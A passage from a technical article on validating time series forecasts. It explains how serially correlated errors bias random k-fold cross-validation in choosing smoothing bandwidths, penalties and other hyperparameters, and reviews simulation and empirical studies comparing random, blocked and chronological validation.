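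In one demonstration, De Brabanter and colleagues took 200 points on a smooth, hump-shaped curve and added sets of errors with increasingly strong correlation within each set, all built from the same random numbers. The corrected method in this table leaves a gap around each test point and uses the data to set the gap's width.

| Correlation between neighbouring errors | Bandwidth, ordinary cross-validation | Bandwidth, corrected method |
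|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| 0.37 | 0.0084 | 0.13 |
| 0.61 | 0.0072 | 0.13 |

The points are 0.005 apart, so the ordinary bandwidth shrinks from 18 steps to fewer than two.

A larger simulation in the same paper measured how much such choices hurt performance. It used 400 points, 100 repetitions at each level of correlation, and a least squares support vector machine, a kernel method with a penalty and a bandwidth.

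| Correlation between neighbouring errors | Curve error, ordinary cross-validation | Curve error, corrected method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.0031 | 0.0048 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.0091 | 0.0092 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0138 | 0.0105 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.0482 | 0.0160 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.0161 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.033 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.069 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 5.1 |

Ordinary cross-validation works well when errors are independent, and slightly better than the correction when they are negatively correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, its curve error is nearly seven times as large. The correction's error also rises with correlation, since slow random swings are hard to separate from the curve even with a well-chosen window. These runs used leave-one-out, but De Brabanter and colleagues report that the findings also hold for k-fold cross-validation.

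Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Hart tested a related criterion in simulations, one that estimates the error of the fitted curve by assuming independent errors. With a correlation of 0.7 and the larger of two noise levels, the best bandwidth averaged about 17 steps for 100 observations and 42 for 300, but the criterion selected about 2.5 steps in both cases. With 300 observations, it selected the same bandwidth in all 100 simulated series.

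Both papers also analyse an index of European wheat prices from 1500 to 1869. De Brabanter and colleagues got a bandwidth of 1.55 years from ordinary leave-one-out and 29 years from the corrected method. Hart got 2.1 years assuming independent errors, and 24 or 37 years allowing for correlation, depending on the error model. Nobody knows the true curve behind these prices, so the example shows how much the chosen bandwidth can change on real data, but not how much accuracy is lost as a result. Hart notes that the rough curve would be useful for estimating missing values in the series, while the smooth ones describe its slow movements.

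Statisticians have proposed several corrections. Chu and Marron's *Comparison of Two Bandwidth Selectors with Dependent Errors* (1991) derives the large-sample distribution of the cross-validated bandwidth and studies two corrections, including one that leaves a gap around each test point. Hall and colleagues later proved that a gap of suitable size leads to the best bandwidth in large samples, even when observations far apart are correlated. In their simulations with 1,600 observations, gaps of 40 or 60 points on each side worked when the correlation between neighbours was about 0.82. But at a correlation of about 0.975, no plausible gap worked, and almost every run ended at the narrowest bandwidth the method allowed.

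Hart introduced another correction in 1994 and called it "time series cross-validation", a name now commonly used for rolling-origin validation. Hall and colleagues describe Hart's correction as suitable when a parametric model can represent the correlation. Hart and Lee (2005), in *Robustness of one-sided cross-validation to autocorrelation*, examined a method that compares bandwidths using smoothers that take data from only one side of each point. They found it reliable under moderate serial correlation, where ordinary cross-validation was not.

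Serial correlation causes more trouble in some smoothing problems than in others. Kim and Cox (1996), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Smoothing of Time Series*, extended an earlier proof by Härdle and Vieu that cross-validation chooses the best bandwidth in large samples for certain time series models. Hart and Vieu (1990), in *Data-Driven Bandwidth Choice for Density Estimation Based on Dependent Data*, reached a similar result for estimating how often a series takes each value, although their simulations showed problems once the correlation was strong enough. A kernel smoother that predicts from lagged values averages over past moments when the series had similar values. In both settings, points with similar inputs need not be close in time, so the neighbours that get the most weight need not share the test point's error.

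### Penalties, tree depth and early stopping

The bandwidth results extend most directly to other smoothers. *Smoothing data with correlated errors* treats nearest-neighbour averages, kernel smoothers and smoothing splines (curves with a penalty on roughness) as one family. Once the smoothing parameter is set, each predicts with a weighted sum of the data, so the covariance identity applies to all of them. *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors* (Opsomer, Wang and Yang, 2001) reviews the failure of several popular methods for choosing smoothing parameters, and covers splines and wavelets as well as kernels.

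A change to the second example shows how a penalty can go wrong. Suppose the penalty multiplies the two-value average by a factor s, where s = 1 means no penalty and s = 0 means a penalty so strong that the model always predicts the mean. The errors are then

validation: 1 − 1.6s + 0.82s²

ten steps ahead: 1 − 0.193s + 0.9s².

The validation error is lowest at s = 0.976, which is almost no penalty, but the ten-step forecast error is lowest at s = 0.107, which is a very strong penalty. Choosing s by validation error raises the forecast error from 0.99 to 1.67, or by 69%. This calculation is exact, but only for a model that averages neighbours in time.

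De Brabanter and colleagues tested more realistic penalties in simulations, again measuring curve error. They tuned the bandwidth and penalty of a support vector machine together, on 200 simulated datasets for each of two error patterns. In this method, a larger regularization constant means a weaker penalty. In one pattern, neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.5 and errors further apart had none. Ordinary leave-one-out chose an average constant of about 105,000 and had a curve error of 0.90, compared with 6.87 and 0.038 for the corrected method. In the other pattern, where correlation extended further, ordinary leave-one-out chose an average constant of 226 and had a curve error of 0.39, compared with 2.27 and 0.019. Because both hyperparameters changed at once, these results do not show how much of the extra error came from the penalty. The paper also presents the shift towards weaker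 penalties as a rule of thumb, without a proof, and in its simulation across correlation levels, ordinary leave-one-out sometimes chose the smaller constant.

For splines as well, a wrong assumption about the correlation can lead cross-validation and related criteria to choose a curve that is either too rough or too smooth. Krivobokova and Kauermann (2007), in *A Note on Penalized Spline Smoothing with Correlated Errors*, describe these criteria as extremely sensitive to such an error. They show that choosing the penalty by maximum likelihood is more robust and avoids both problems if the assumption is only moderately wrong.

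Penalized regressions on lagged inputs need more caution, because the model may already account for the serial correlation. Babii and colleagues say that standard k-fold fails when the model is misspecified, because the structure it omits leaves the errors correlated. They discuss the lasso, a regression that penalizes the size of its coefficients, and a variant with two tuning parameters, but they do not say whether the chosen penalty would be too weak or too strong. Too weak seems more likely where a weaker penalty lets the model track errors shared by neighbouring rows, though this is a plausible extension of the smoothing results rather than a theorem.

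The effect of tree depth can be calculated exactly in a special case, where a tree is fitted to 1,024 days of the shop's sales with the date as its only input, and each level cuts every interval in half. A tree of depth 7 then has leaves of eight days, and a tree of depth 8 has leaves of four. The tree predicts the average of the training values in a leaf, and for any future date it uses the last leaf. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the prediction for each day is the average sales of the other days in its leaf.

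| Depth | Days per leaf | Validation error | One-step forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 7.29 | 10.09 |
| 7 | 8 | **6.29** | 7.69 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.44 | **6.88** |
| 9 | 2 | 9.00 | 7.25 |

Validation selects depth 7, which is too shallow for forecasting the next day. In the series with a fixed mean and correlated errors, it selects too great a depth for the same kind of tree. A tree with two-day leaves has a validation error of 0.40 there, compared with 1 for a tree that predicts the mean, but its error ten steps ahead is 1.71. Real trees choose their splits from the data and usually have inputs other than the date, so neither result applies to them directly. Depth probably matters most when an input identifies the time of a row closely enough for the tree to group neighboring rows. The date does this, and so can a slowly changing input such as a cumulative total.

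Early stopping ends training when the validation error stops falling, which makes the number of training rounds a hyperparameter. In the simplest case, it works the same way as the penalty above. Suppose a model starts by predicting the mean, and each round moves its prediction a tenth of the remaining way towards the two-value average. After t rounds, the factor s is 1 − 0.9ᵗ. The validation error is lowest after 35 rounds, while the ten-step forecast error is lowest after one.

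Neural networks and boosted trees plausibly behave similarly, since later rounds of training often fit finer detail, and some of that detail may be error that the test point shares with its neighbours. The simple model does not prove this. Training a large network changes many features of its predictions at once, and the shop's sales show that the extra optimism is not always greater for the candidate that follows the data more closely.

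## Under what conditions is random k-fold still valid?

A series can be strongly serially correlated without making random k-fold too optimistic. In the covariance identity, the optimism comes from correlation between a held-out point's random error and the prediction for that point. A model with the right lags can remove this correlation. In the series where each value equals 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise, a model that uses the previous value leaves only the noise unexplained, and one day's noise doesn't help predict the next day's.

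Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation* that standard random k-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated. The score then properly estimates the one-step forecast error, even though the models train partly on later rows. An earlier version, *A Note on the Validity of Cross-Validation for Evaluating Time Series Prediction*, appeared as a working paper in 2015.

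### The assumptions and the argument

Write each row of the table as yₜ = g(xₜ) + εₜ. Here xₜ holds the lags, g(xₜ) is the best prediction that the past allows, and εₜ is the error that remains. The argument needs five conditions:

- The inputs are lags of the series and nothing else.
- The series is stationary, so that g and the variance of the errors stay the same.
- The model has enough lags, and enough flexibility, to reproduce g or come close to it.
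- Each error averages zero whatever happened before it. Statisticians call such errors a martingale difference sequence, and they are always uncorrelated.
- The analyst measures squared error at a horizon of one step.

The reasoning then runs as follows.

1. Fit the model on the other folds and let pₜ be its prediction for a held-out row. By the covariance identity, the expected squared error is σ² + E(g(xₜ) − pₜ)² − 2 Cov(εₜ, pₜ).
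2. The noise variance σ² is the same for a held-out row as for a future value, because the series is stationary.
3. The covariance is close to zero. The prediction depends on the errors in the training rows, and these are uncorrelated with εₜ.
4. The remaining term is the distance between the fitted function and g. With uncorrelated errors, shuffled rows pin down g about as well as the same number of past rows would.
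5. The total therefore matches the one-step forecast error, apart from the small effect of training on a share 1 − 1/k of the data.

Overlapping rows do little harm under these conditions. In the six-value series, row 2's target of 18 is also an input in rows 3 and 4, where it determines the point at which g is sampled. The fit there depends on the errors of rows 3 and 4, which are unrelated to row 2's error.

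### What goes wrong when a condition fails

A model that always predicts the average of its training data is an autoregression with no lags. On the 0.9 series, scaled to a variance of 1, it leaves all the serial correlation in its errors. With 200 values, leave-one-out gives an expected squared error of 0.92, which is 8% below the real one-step error of 1.00. With 2,000 values, the estimate is only 0.9% too low, because each neighbour has a weight of about 1/2,000 in the average. Hewamalage and colleagues likewise describe how an underfitted model leaves correlation in its errors, which makes cross-validation understate its forecast error.

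This fault wouldn't change the choice between the average and a model with one lag. The one-lag model's error is about 0.19, so the real difference in error is roughly ten times the optimism. The optimism can be far larger for a flexible model that gives large weights to rows close in time, as the smoothing examples showed.

Some series cannot be written exactly as an autoregression with a finite number of lags. In a moving average process, for example, each value is the current noise plus θ times the previous noise. When this process is written as an autoregression, lag k has a weight of size θᵏ. If θ is 0.5, the sixth lag has a weight of 0.016 and a model with five lags misses almost nothing, but if θ is 0.9, the weight is 0.53 and five lags are far from enough. A model can also miss part of the dependence when it has the right lags but the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to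 a curved relation.

The result does not cover models that use inputs from outside the series, because some of these inputs, such as the date, identify the rows closest in time. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore endorse random k-fold only for setups without outside variables.

The second step of the argument fails when the data drift. Suppose the noise variance is 1 for the first 80% of a series and 4 for the last 20%. Even a perfect model gets an average score of 1.6 in random k-fold, but its next forecasts will have an expected squared error of 4 if the noise stays at its new level, so the estimate is 60% too low. This error comes from including the earlier, less noisy period in the average, not from shuffling, so blocked k-fold would give the same 1.6.

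Forecasting more than one step ahead produces correlated errors even when the model is correct. The error of a two-step forecast contains two shocks, and the next day's error shares one of them. In the 0.9 series, the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.50 for two-step forecasts and 0.87 for ten-step forecasts. A model that meets the condition for one-step forecasts therefore fails that condition when the analyst retrains it on the same lags to predict ten steps ahead.

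### A bias that survives the conditions

The third step of the argument is an approximation. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that the covariance is generally not zero in a finite series, even when the errors form a martingale difference sequence. Burman and Nolan first claimed in 1992 that such errors make cross-validation safe. Lusompa argues that both their proof and the 2018 proof assume the covariance is zero and then analyse a different term, the variance of the fitted function.

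The counterexample is a series that depends on its previous value alone, fitted with the correct one-lag model. Leave row i out and estimate the coefficient from the other rows:

b = Σ xⱼyⱼ / Σ xⱼ².

The held-out error εᵢ is part of yᵢ, and through yᵢ it affects every later value of the series. Those later values enter both sums, so b is not independent of εᵢ. If the denominator were fixed, the covariance would still be exactly zero, because the later of any two errors has mean zero given everything before it. But the denominator varies with the data and depends partly on εᵢ. The last row is an exception because no values come after it.

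Lusompa also notes that the bias can differ between candidates and so change which one is selected. The bias would disappear if the inputs were unrelated to the errors at all times, past and future, but lagged inputs can't meet that condition. It shrinks to zero as the series grows. Lusompa doesn't estimate its size, and recommends block methods with a gap to anyone worried about it. Because the bias comes only from variation in the denominator, it is probably small compared with ordinary sampling noise unless the series is very short or the model has many coefficients for its length. Lusompa shows that the theorem is not exact, contrary to its reputation, but does not show that random k-fold performs badly in practice.

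### The residual test

An analyst can check the errors directly. Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar* provides an R function that cross-validates an autoregressive model, with random or blocked folds, and applies a Ljung–Box test to the residuals. A significant result is a sign of underfitting, in which case the analyst should discard the cross-validated errors.

The test combines the residuals' correlations at several lags into one number. Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, gives the statistic as

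Q = T(T + 2) × Σ rₖ² / (T − k),

where T is the number of residuals, rₖ is their correlation at lag k, and the sum runs from lag 1 to lag h. If the residuals are uncorrelated, Q follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom, less the number of fitted parameters. Large values are evidence of correlation. Hyndman observes that forecasters have very little practical advice on how to choose h. The default in *CVar* is 24, with 20 suggested for yearly series.

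The choice of h affects what the test can detect. Suppose 200 residuals have a correlation of 0.2 at lag 1 and none at other lags. Lag 1 contributes 8.1 to Q. With h = 1 and no adjustment for fitted parameters, the 5% threshold is 3.8, so the test rejects. With h = 24, the other 23 lags add about 1 each by chance, which brings Q to about 31 on average. The threshold is now 36.4, so the residuals would pass more often than not. In the smoothing simulations by De Brabanter and colleagues, a correlation of 0.2 was enough to triple the curve error.

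Passing the test also leaves several conditions unchecked. The test measures correlation in the residuals, so it can miss a change in their variance, and it cannot detect a change that begins after the data end. One-step residuals give no information about ten-step errors. A pass for one hyperparameter setting does not mean the others would pass, because a sensible grid deliberately ranges from settings that are too simple to settings that are too complex, and the simple ones are the most likely to fail.

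Complex candidate models usually meet the condition. A model with ten lags contains the right model for a series that needs only two, so its errors are uncorrelated. Random k-fold then penalizes the eight useless lags much as it would with independent data. *Forecasting*, in a subsection by Bergmeir, notes that the condition holds especially when models overfit. *lassopack* (2019), which describes software for penalized regression, says that k-fold can be used for autoregressions with more lags than necessary, as long as they are not otherwise badly misspecified.

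### Tests on stationary series

In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (2012), Bergmeir and Benítez asked whether the theoretical objections to shuffling mattered in practice. The full study also appears in Bergmeir's doctoral thesis, *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting* (2013).

The two researchers simulated 80 stationary series of 1,000 values. Half had relevant lags of at most five steps, and the other half had lags reaching back between 10 and 30 steps. They added 29 series from two forecasting competitions, nearly all real measurements, such as gasoline prices, tunnel traffic and airport arrival times. They held back the last 20% of each series. On the rest, they tuned a support vector machine, a neural network and a lasso, and fitted a linear autoregression with no settings to tune. They estimated the error with random 5-fold, blocked 5-fold,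 a final block and up to three other procedures, then compared each estimate with the one-step error on the held-back data.

Shuffling did not make the error estimates systematically too low. On the simulated series with few lags, the estimates tended to be too high, particularly when the researchers measured errors relative to a forecast that repeats the last value. The clearer difference was that procedures with a single test set gave more scattered, less reliable estimates than those that averaged over five. Across all procedures, Bergmeir's plots show the later RMSE at roughly 0.9 to 1.15 times the estimated RMSE for the simulated series with few lags, and roughly 0.6 to 1.8 times for those with many.

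The researchers set up these experiments in a way that made the theorem's conditions likely to hold. They gave the models the correct lags for the simulated series and excluded competition series that failed a stationarity test. They still recommended blocked k-fold as the standard procedure because it also uses all the data and avoids most of the theoretical problem.

The 2018 paper's simulation used three stationary processes: an autoregression with three lags, a moving average and a seasonal autoregression. According to *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, each process generated 1,000 series of 200 values, and cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a final-block holdout as long as the model was correctly specified.

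### Tests on real series

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič) raises two objections to this evidence. The comparisons used several test folds for cross-validation but only a final block for chronological validation, which can also use several test periods. They also used stationary series, most of them artificial, which lack the changes that real series undergo.

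*A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues, 2017) compared ten procedures on 53 real series and on 200 simulated series from each of the three processes, each 700 values long. Cross-validation was usable on the simulated series, but chronological methods gave the most accurate estimates on the real ones.

A 2019 preprint of *Evaluating time series forecasting models* extended the test to 62 real series of half-hourly, hourly or daily data, each with about 950 to 3,000 values. The researchers used 11 procedures to estimate the error of a rule-based regression model from the first 70% of each series, then ranked the procedures by the absolute difference between the estimate and the model's actual error on the last 30%. One of the procedures was repeated holdout, which picks ten random cut points, trains on a stretch before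 each cut and tests on a shorter stretch after it.

| Data | Most accurate estimates | Random k-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated autoregression | Rolling-origin validation with a gap | Better than final-block holdout |
| Simulated moving average | Blocked k-fold with a gap | In the best group, with the other k-fold variants |
| Simulated seasonal series | No clear winner | Better than final-block holdout |
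| 31 stationary real series | Random k-fold, then repeated holdout | First |
| 31 non-stationary real series | Final-block and repeated holdout | Among the worst |

The good result for the moving average suggests that random k-fold can be valid even when the model is only approximately correct. The models had only five lags, but the simulation usually drew a θ with an absolute value below 0.5, for which five lags capture nearly all of the dependence on past values.

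Across all 62 real series, cross-validation tended to understate the error, and chronological methods tended to overstate it. Ranks do not measure the size of the differences in accuracy, so the last-ranked procedure could be only slightly less accurate than the others. The conclusions were similar when the researchers replaced the rule-based model with a lasso or a random forest.

Random k-fold's first place on the stationary real series deserves some caution. Nine of those 31 series are daily share prices of aerospace companies over the same four years. The researchers differenced them, so they modelled daily changes in share prices, which are close to unpredictable. A model therefore has little to gain from later data, just as shuffling brought no gain on the currency pairs in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*.

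The 2020 journal version of *Evaluating time series forecasting models* raises the number of real series to 174. It concludes that blocked k-fold is suitable for stationary series and that repeated holdout is the most accurate for non-stationary ones. It no longer recommends random k-fold in either case.

A 2018 study of large Twitter datasets by Mozetič and colleagues is also evidence against shuffling. According to the 2019 preprint, random cross-validation was significantly worse than blocked cross-validation at evaluating classifiers, while the best cross-validation and chronological procedures did not differ significantly.

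### The disagreement over shuffling

Some practitioners reject random folds for any time series. *What's Wrong With My Time Series*, a 2017 post on the clothing company Stitch Fix's technical blog, argues that holding out a point does not remove all the information about it, because nearby values are correlated. This objection holds when the errors are correlated, but correlated values alone are not enough to establish it. The post adds that many time series models cannot run with random gaps, but this does not apply to models fitted to a table of lagged values.

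Hyndman's R-bloggers post *cross validation for time series* (2016) says that k-fold can be applied to any model whose inputs are lagged values of the series, including autoregressions and many machine learning methods. This claim is broader than the 2018 theorem, which also requires uncorrelated errors. An analyst who took the post literally would skip the residual test that the accompanying software performs.

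*The Surprising Robustness of Partial Least Squares* (2024), a forecasting paper, takes a middle position. It accepts k-fold for models with uncorrelated errors but in general requires training on past data.

The main practical argument for random k-fold is that it tests more forecasts from a short series. With 200 rows, holding out the last fifth tests 40 forecasts, while 5-fold tests 200. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimated mean squared error has a standard error of about 22% with 40 forecasts and 10% with 200. That reduction could justify an optimistic bias of 8%, as in the model with no lags.

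Testing every row is a weaker argument for random k-fold when the alternative is blocked k-fold, which also tests every row, or rolling-origin validation, which tests far more rows than a single final block does. The 2019 preprint looked for a small-sample advantage by varying the length of the simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values, and found that length had no noticeable effect on the accuracy of any procedure's estimates.

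Later work has narrowed the case for random k-fold without overturning it. The 2019 and 2020 results limit it to stationary series, and according to Lusompa's note, the theorem holds only approximately in short ones. These experiments all measured how close an error estimate came to the true error. Cerqueira and colleagues later tested directly which procedure picks the best forecasting model.

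## How much forecast accuracy is lost by choosing with random k-fold?

Two large experiments have measured how accurately models chosen by random k-fold forecast. In both, choosing this way typically lost little or no accuracy, and choosing on a recent stretch of data usually lost more. Some gains and losses were larger than these averages, including in a set of quarterly economic forecasts where random k-fold did worst.

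### Fifty candidates on 3,111 series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2023), in the journal version of *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, asked how often a validation method picks the best candidate model and how much accuracy is lost when it doesn't. They compared ten methods, including random k-fold and a final-block holdout, on 3,111 time series. Each series had 50 candidate models, which all used lags as inputs and forecast one step ahead.

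The experiment ran as follows for each series.

1. Set aside the last 30% of the values.
2. Score all 50 candidates on the first 70% with each validation method. Each method picks the candidate to which it gives the lowest error.
3. Measure the candidates' errors on the last 30%. The one with the lowest error there counts as the best.
4. Compute the selection loss as a percentage of the best candidate's error.

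Random k-fold picked the best candidate for 9% of the series, while a random guess would succeed 2% of the time. All the methods had low success rates, though significantly better than guessing. The typical losses were small:

| Median selection loss | Random k-fold | Best method | Final-block holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,111 series | 0.32% | 0.28% | 0.58% |
| 371 short series | 1.30% | 1.28% | 2.25% |

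Across all the series, random k-fold lost 0.04 percentage points more than the best method, and the final-block holdout lost 0.30 points more. Cerqueira and colleagues found no considerable differences between the approaches and concluded that breaking the time order is generally not a problem for selection. The 2020 comparison of error estimates was less favorable to random k-fold.

On the short series, every method lost about four times as much accuracy. The gap between random k-fold and the best method did not grow, but the gap between random k-fold and the final-block holdout rose from 0.26 to 0.95 points. The final block of a short series has few forecasts to test, so its scores are noisy. These results suggest that this noise reduced accuracy more than shuffling did.

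A method can miss the best candidate 91% of the time and still lose only 0.32% because many candidates were nearly as good as the best one. Finding the best of a dozen models with almost equal errors is mostly luck. This result is reassuring for an analyst who compares several sensible models, but less so for one who searches a grid running from a two-day window to a two-year one, where a wrong choice can lose as much accuracy as in the bandwidth simulations by De Brabanter and colleagues.

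Part of the measured loss comes from luck in the test period. Suppose all 50 candidates were equally good, and their errors on the last 30% varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2%. The luckiest of the 50 would beat the average by about 0.45%, and any selection method would appear to lose that much. Real candidates are tested on the same values, so their errors rise and fall together and the effect is smaller. This luck raises the measured loss of every method, so it does not explain the differences between them.

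The losses in the table are medians, but the distribution of losses has long tails, so losses on the worse half of the series can be much larger. If 60 out of 100 series lose 0.3% and the other 40 lose 15%, the median loss is 0.3% but the mean is 6.2%. A retailer forecasting thousands of products would care about the mean, while someone responsible for a single important series would care about the chance of a large loss.

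The experiment's design also suited random k-fold, because one-step forecasts from lagged values come close to the conditions under which Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo proved it valid. The experiment did not test long horizons or models with the date as an input, the settings where the ranking of candidates reversed in the earlier examples.

### US economic forecasts from 1980 to 2017

A second experiment, in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2019), includes longer horizons. It covers five monthly US series: industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer prices, housing starts and the term spread, which is the ten-year interest rate minus the Federal Reserve's overnight rate. The forecasts are for 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead, for every month from January 1980 to December 2017. Each forecast used data from 1960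 up to its origin.

The researchers chose hyperparameters again every two years. They compared four ways of choosing them:

- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) needs no held-out data. It adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of training error. For a linear regression with n observations and p parameters, it is n × ln(training mean squared error) + p × ln(n), and the model with the lowest value wins.
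- The Akaike information criterion (AIC) works the same way but charges 2 per parameter instead of ln(n), so it favors larger models.
- Random 5-fold cross-validation. The supplement confirms that the researchers split the data randomly into five subsets, so this method did shuffle the observations.
- Validation on the last 25% of the available data. The models train on everything before each test period, with a gap to preserve the forecast horizon, and the researchers refitted them every 12 months as the training data grew. This is rolling-origin validation confined to the most recent quarter of the data.

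For every series except the term spread, the target is average growth or change over the whole horizon, so two neighbouring 12-month targets share 11 months. This overlap makes the forecast errors serially correlated, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues say k-fold should underperform when the residuals are correlated.

The paper's main comparison uses two linear models. The first is an autoregression with four candidates, which use 1, 3, 6 or 12 lags. The second adds factors, which are a few summary series computed from 134 economic indicators. Its 48 candidates differ in the number of factors and in the lags.

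The researchers measured accuracy by the out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared forecast error to the variance of the target. The table gives the change in R² compared with BIC, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. An asterisk marks a difference from BIC that is significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Both models | Lags only | Lags and factors |
|---|---|---|---|
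| Random 5-fold | −0.04 (0.80) | +0.24 (0.41) | −0.31 (0.71) |
| Last 25% | −1.35 (0.80) | −1.26 (0.41)* | −1.44 (0.71)* |
| AIC | −0.51 (0.80) | −0.37 (0.41) | −0.65 (0.71) |

Random 5-fold performed about as well as BIC, while validation on the last 25% performed worse. A fall of 1.35 points in R² means that the mean squared error rose by 1.35% of the target's variance. For a model with an R² of 30%, this raises the mean squared error by about 1.9% and the root mean squared error by about 1%. These effects are small compared with that of switching from linear to nonlinear models, which improved R² by up to 23 points in the same study.

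The estimates are also uncertain. The standard error for random 5-fold is 0.80, so its result is compatible with a loss or gain of about 1.6 points. The last-25% method did significantly worse than BIC for each model separately but not for the two together. Every comparison in the table is with BIC, so none directly tests whether random 5-fold beat the last-25% method. With absolute instead of squared errors, the last-25% method was significantly worse than BIC for the two models together, and random 5-fold again matched BIC.

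Based on these results, the study strongly recommends standard k-fold as the best practice if forecasters must use cross-validation to choose hyperparameters. That conclusion remains in the abstract of the published article, which accompanies *How is machine learning useful for macroeconomic forecasting? (replication data)* (Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2022).

### The role of recessions

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trace the weakness of the last-25% method mostly to recessions. In their data, smaller models tended to forecast better in expansions and larger ones in recessions. A validation period that contains mostly expansion therefore favors small models, which then do badly when a recession begins.

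For the choice made at the start of 2008, for example, the data covered 48 years. The last quarter of the data, from 1996 to 2007, contained only the short recession of 2001. Random k-fold also tested the candidates on the deeper recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s.

The regression results partly support this account. For the model with lags only, adding the recession effect to the basic effect puts random 5-fold 3.2 points ahead of BIC during recessions and the last-25% method 0.1 points ahead. For the model with factors, the same calculation puts random 5-fold 1.0 point ahead and the last-25% method 4.1 points behind, but neither recession effect is statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all the models they had tuned by cross-validation, the last-25% method's failures for industrial production, unemployment and the term spread again came mostly from recessions.

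If this account is right, random k-fold won because it tested candidates on the whole history, and shuffling contributed little. The study did not include blocked k-fold, which covers the same history without shuffling, or rolling-origin validation that starts early in the sample. The experiment therefore compares broad with recent validation periods as much as shuffled with ordered ones.

### Results for individual models

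Differences for individual models can be much larger than the averages across models. The next table shows how much each model's root mean squared forecast error changes when it is tuned by random 5-fold instead of on the last 25%. The percentages are calculated from the errors that the study reports for each model. A negative percentage means that random 5-fold gave the lower error.

| Model and series | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
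|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression, industrial production | −0.8% | −2.1% | +0.2% | −0.1% | +0.1% |
| Kernel ridge regression, industrial production | −7.4% | −14.0% | −4.5% | −3.6% | −2.3% |
| Kernel ridge regression, term spread | −6.7% | +11.6% | +15.7% | +12.5% | +10.9% |
| Random forest, term spread | −0.6% | +6.2% | +1.0% | −0.8% | −2.1% |

The models in all four rows use only lags as inputs. Kernel ridge regression is a flexible method with a penalty and a bandwidth, and it gives more weight to training examples whose inputs resemble those of the forecast. The linear autoregression has only four candidates, so the choice between them can't change its forecasts much.

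The choice of validation method mattered far more for kernel ridge regression. Random 5-fold gave better forecasts of industrial production at every horizon, but worse forecasts of the term spread at every horizon beyond one month. The term spread is the only series the researchers forecast as a level rather than as growth or a change. Levels usually move slowly, so rows close in time have similar inputs and correlated multi-month errors. Random k-fold can then underestimate error more for candidates that rely heavily on neighbouring rows, and so select one that relies on them too much. This could explain the term spread results, but the study did not test it, and the random forest shows no consistent pattern on the same series. The study also did not test whether the individual differences are larger than chance would produce.

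Averaged over all the models that the researchers tuned by both methods, random 5-fold did at least as well as the other method for almost every series and horizon. The exceptions were housing starts and the 24-month horizon for models with many indicators, and inflation for models with lags only.

### A less favorable result in quarterly data

The supplement repeats the experiment on quarterly US data, with forecasts of GDP, consumption, investment, income and prices up to eight quarters ahead. The numbers are again changes in R² compared with BIC.

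| Method | Both models | Lags only | Lags and factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5-fold | −4.25 (1.94)* | −0.19 (0.42) | −8.30 (1.79)* |
| Last 25% | −2.85 (1.89) | +0.99 (0.38)* | −6.69 (2.16)* |
| AIC | −2.18 (1.82) | +0.36 (0.32) | −4.72 (1.60)* |

Here random 5-fold performed worst in every column. In the model with factors it lost 8.30 points, a large loss compared with the monthly results.

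Temporal leakage probably explains only a small part of the loss. AIC lost 4.72 points even though it uses no held-out data and so cannot have leakage between folds. Validation on the last 25% lost 6.69 points without training on the future. BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily than AIC, and in the monthly data both forms of cross-validation also chose larger models than BIC. Quarterly data have a third as many rows, so large models are harder to fit. AIC, last-25% validation and random 5-fold therefore probably all chose models that were too large. Random 5-fold lost 1.6 points more than last-25% validation, but that gap is smaller than either method's standard error.

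The quarterly results weaken the general recommendation of k-fold. In a third run, on monthly Canadian data with forecasts from 2000 to 2017, cross-validation made little difference to accuracy. Across the three runs, neither random k-fold nor validation on recent data did consistently better, but BIC was hard to beat for linear models.

### Biased scores and noisy scores

Random k-fold can select well even though its error estimates are often too low, partly because bias common to all candidates cancels when they are compared. It also averages over more forecasts than a single test block provides, which reduces noise, and trains on more data than early rounds of rolling-origin validation do.

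A simple model shows how bias and noise trade off. Candidate A has a lower true forecast error than candidate B by an amount D. Leakage gives B extra optimism u, and the difference between their validation scores varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation s. If that variation follows a normal distribution, the probability of choosing B, the worse candidate, is

P(wrong choice) = Φ((u − D)/s),

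where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A larger u makes the wrong choice more likely. When u is smaller than D, so does a larger s.

In the earlier 200-row example, random 5-fold gives 200 test forecasts and a final block gives 40. Both methods train on 160 rows at a time. If the errors are roughly independent, s is proportional to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so it is √5 ≈ 2.24 times as large for the final block. The example uses D = 1 and, for random 5-fold on 200 rows, s = 1. The final block has no leakage, so its u is always zero.

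| Extra optimism of the worse candidate under random 5-fold | Random 5-fold, 200 rows | Final block, 200 rows | Random 5-fold, 2,000 rows | Final block, 2,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 33% | 0.1% | 8% |
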